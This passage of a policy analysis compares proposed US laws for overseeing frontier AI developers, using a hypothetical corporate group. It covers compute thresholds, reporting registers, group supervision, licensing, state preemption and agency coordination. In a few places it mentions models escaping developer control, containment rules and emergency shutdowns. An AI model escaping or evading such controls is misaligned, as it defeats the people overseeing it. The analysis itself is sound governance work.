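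Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has remedies, such as banking's tests of common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. But their sample definition refers only to "an individual or entity". If a Texas subsidiary pays for the chips and a California subsidiary pays the researchers, each could claim to be under the threshold. It would be simpler for the statute to count affiliates' spending together, as California's SB 53 does with revenue, than to go to court.

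Another objection is that a regulator responsible for all of a company's risky activities could demand almost anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not really answer this objection, because they do not choose the duties. Legislators could limit the danger by listing the risks and giving the company a right to appeal.

A test based on AI spending would burden unrelated business less than SB 53's revenue test, since an oil company with a small AI team would stay outside it. But once a company was covered, duties on "the entity" could extend to unrelated operations such as its satellites or shopping website. The statute should therefore limit those duties to the people and subsidiaries that perform or supervise central functions.

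### Separate reports

A reporting law would require anyone who buys or leases compute above a set capacity to report the contract. Developers would report each large training run before it starts, and their internal use of models at regular intervals. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 rule would have covered the compute contracts and training runs.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, has the most detailed plan for overseeing internal use. Its blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would require developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated AI research, and to report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The reports would include figures an auditor could check, such as the share of compute that AI systems use for autonomous research and the share of their output that a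 person reviews. Developers' own estimates of the researcher hours saved would only supplement these figures.

A public office would keep the reports in a register, which could also help stop sales. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) restates a proposal that Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly made in 2023. Developers would register their most advanced models before deploying them and confidentially disclose the compute, data, tests and known risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that an applicant may work in the country. Officials could quickly cut a model off from its customers by suspending its registration. Suspension would have little effect on a model with no customers, and Hadfield leaves open whether companies should check registration for purely internal use.

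In the example group, the Texas subsidiary would report its lease in January, and the California subsidiary would report the training run in February and internal use from the summer. An official could receive three accurate reports without realising that they described one project, so each report should name the ultimate parent and use the same reference number for the planned model.

Reports require few resources, but they can be false, and an office that only collects them cannot stop what a developer is doing. ARI would add government examinations, penalise knowingly false statements and protect developers that correct their own mistakes in good faith.

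### One supervisor for the group

A group-supervision law would name a lead authority and let it collect information from every company under common control. The parent company would have to make its subsidiaries cooperate. It would also have to pay for the security that the developer promises in its safety framework, and share liability for fines.

Regulating the parent company would extend oversight to every central function, because the parent sets the budget for all of them. For example, officials could ask a Delaware parent for the board paper that approved a chip lease, or order it to pay for more guards in Texas.

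A new agency or a division of the Commerce Department could run the system. ARI's blueprint includes a standing oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, but it places no duties on parent companies. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would license the company itself. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new authority. No company could own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, so the example group would presumably have to give up either its data-centre business or its models. The proposal is a framework without bill text and does not define "AI company".

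Group supervision fails if the supervisor looks for the wrong danger, as AIG's supervisor did. It is also weaker when the parent company is abroad. If the example group moved its parent from Delaware to Singapore, American officials would have to put pressure on the parent through its subsidiaries. They would also need separate powers over an independent cloud company that operated the group's chips.

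### Approval before training or release

Under a licensing law, a developer would need permission before taking the next step. The law would set criteria, a deadline for officials to decide and a route of appeal.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act can be mistaken for a licensing law, but it requires only participation in testing. According to the purposes section of the U.S. Congress text, the programme exists to give Congress data for future regulation. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) incorrectly described the bill as keeping systems off the market until they met safety criteria.

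Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). But licensing only the release could prolong internal use. If officials began a 60-day review of the example group's model at the beginning of October, the group would have used it internally for six months instead of four before customers received it.

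Requiring approval for internal use would avoid this. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would have government evaluators inside the company test a model before the company deploys it internally or externally. The Commerce Department could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research.

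Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline on 30 November that also covers early stages of development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* says the outline includes risk assessments before training or internal deployment, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

Approval before training has a more obvious cost. If officials delayed the run by 30 days, the idle chips would cost $144 million at $2 per chip per hour, although the group could probably use some of them for other work.

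Deciding what deserves approval is the harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Without agreed tests, a licensing office would have to rely heavily on its own judgment, and developers could fairly complain that they did not know what they had to prove.

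Opponents of delay also worry about losing ground to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. Holding back releases would deprive Chinese developers of recent models to copy, so the gap might not shrink. Limits on compute or automated research would reduce the American lead. These are one analyst's estimates, but they weaken the claim that every delay helps China by the same amount.

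### The review system under the June 2026 order

The US government already reviews models before release without a licensing statute. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article by two members of Congress.

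In practice, the system may be less voluntary. ARI states that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria, and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, developers face a form of prior approval without published criteria. The example group would probably submit its model by the beginning of September, three months after internal use began.

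### What the federal proposals would let officials see and stop

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. The draft ran to more than 250 pages and included transparency duties and support for safety research, according to a Cato Institute overview. They developed part of it into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced in July. The bill's title, as given in U.S. Congress' *The FRONTIER Act*, refers to the "development and deployment" of frontier AI, so the bill covers more than products. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that vary with the developer's size.

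After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan's November revision adds disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues.

Anthropic's draft bill also starts from the developer's size. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the company's underlying framework covers developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Officials could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and only if the harm would exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths and serious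 injuries. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that these limits could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Amodei's later outline is considerably stricter.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government would be able to block a release and the company could go to court, but the senators had not agreed on who would run the tests.

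ARI's blueprint applies to developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It defines deployment to include internal use. Officials could halt development, internal use or release in an emergency, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

| Proposal | What officials could see before release | What they could stop | Stronger state laws |
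|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluations by outside verifiers, incident reports | Dangerous models | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Release, and dangerous models in an emergency | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations by outside verifiers | Release | Remain |
| Anthropic's draft | Safety plans, incident reports and urgent warnings from evaluators | Release or use, through a judge | Some displaced |
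| Senate negotiators' draft | Test results, but from whom is undecided | Release | Displaced |
| ARI's blueprint | Government examinations, quarterly research reports | Development, internal use or release, in an emergency | Remain |

ARI's order is the only one in the table that would clearly let officials halt the example group's training run in April, and they would need substantial evidence of imminent severe harm if the case went to court.

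ARI's blueprint has no rule for adding up the spending of affiliated companies or making a sister company cooperate. Baker Botts' summary of Anthropic's draft and Stan's account of the Senate talks don't mention one either. The omission is surprising in proposals aimed at a few large companies, and a short clause on common control could fix it.

### Whether state laws survive

A federal law can set a ceiling, which prevents states from going further, or a floor, which lets them add stricter rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act would have displaced state rules for three years. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast describes Trahan's November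 revision as a floor that displaces only weaker laws.

The main argument for a ceiling is that a developer should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would displace state laws. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the draft would override state laws while relying on federal testing frameworks that did not yet exist, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*.

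A delayed start makes a ceiling riskier. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. If it became law in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028, three months after the example group began using its model internally. California's law would cover the group in the meantime because the Act leaves state laws in place. A ceiling with the same delay could leave the group covered by neither the federal measures nor California's law during that period.

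ARI proposes a compromise in which a company that complies with a federal duty also satisfies a state duty on the same conduct, provided the federal duty protects the public at least as well. This would spare companies some duplicate paperwork, but someone would have to decide whether two duties were equivalent.

Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from Governor Gavin Newsom that would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the compute a company could devote to AI systems doing AI research. Such a cap would regulate a central function directly. The recommendations are not law, and the legislature was due to return on 7 December.

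### The position in December 2026

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. Talks on the Senate draft had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass a bill from the summer, co-written by Obernolte, before the new Congress began on 3 January 2027. The bill would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. This would pay for 250 specialists if each cost $400,000 a year, including equipment and support.

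Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto if every member votes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry, so a strong law would probably need his agreement or many Republican votes. Cruz hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Of the three main frontier bills, only the SAFE AI Act currently has support from both parties, and it has one Republican sponsor.

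Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

### Dividing the work with a security agency

A product regulator is well suited to testing models and checking what companies tell customers, while a security agency knows more about foreign spies, stolen weights and attacks on infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department alone decide whether to seek a suspension.

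Suppose that in September 2028 a security agency learns of a plan to steal the example group's model weights from the Texas data centre, where the product regulator is about to test the same model. If the agencies do not talk to each other, the security agency could mistake the testers for thieves, or the regulator could leave open a connection that the thieves could use.

Without coordination, one agency could order the group to disconnect the model while another orders it to keep the model available for testing. One agency should therefore coordinate their instructions and have the final word on ordinary restrictions. The other should be able to order an emergency stop, but it should have to tell the coordinator immediately, and a court should review the order quickly.

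The Commerce Department already has some of the information, because its Bureau of Industry and Security has export records on chips. CAISI is part of the same department, and a statute could let it see the quantities, locations and ultimate parent companies in those records without giving it every commercial detail.

The regulator should also pass evidence of theft, sabotage or an escaped model to the security agency within hours. Routine board papers and test results should stay with the regulator unless the security agency can explain why it needs them. Like auditors, neither agency would normally need its own copy of the weights.

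Companies may disclose less if every safety report can become evidence in an export case. ARI's rule that a truthful disclosure alone never leads to a penalty is a sensible starting point, but it should not excuse an offence that the disclosure reveals. If the California subsidiary reported that it had sent weights to a prohibited buyer, officials should be able to prosecute it for the transfer but not for the report.

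If an order is based on classified intelligence, the California subsidiary may not know what to fix. The law could require an unclassified summary of the danger and let a judge see the rest. Some of the regulator's staff would need security clearances, or they might have to approve a model without knowing that its weights had already been stolen.
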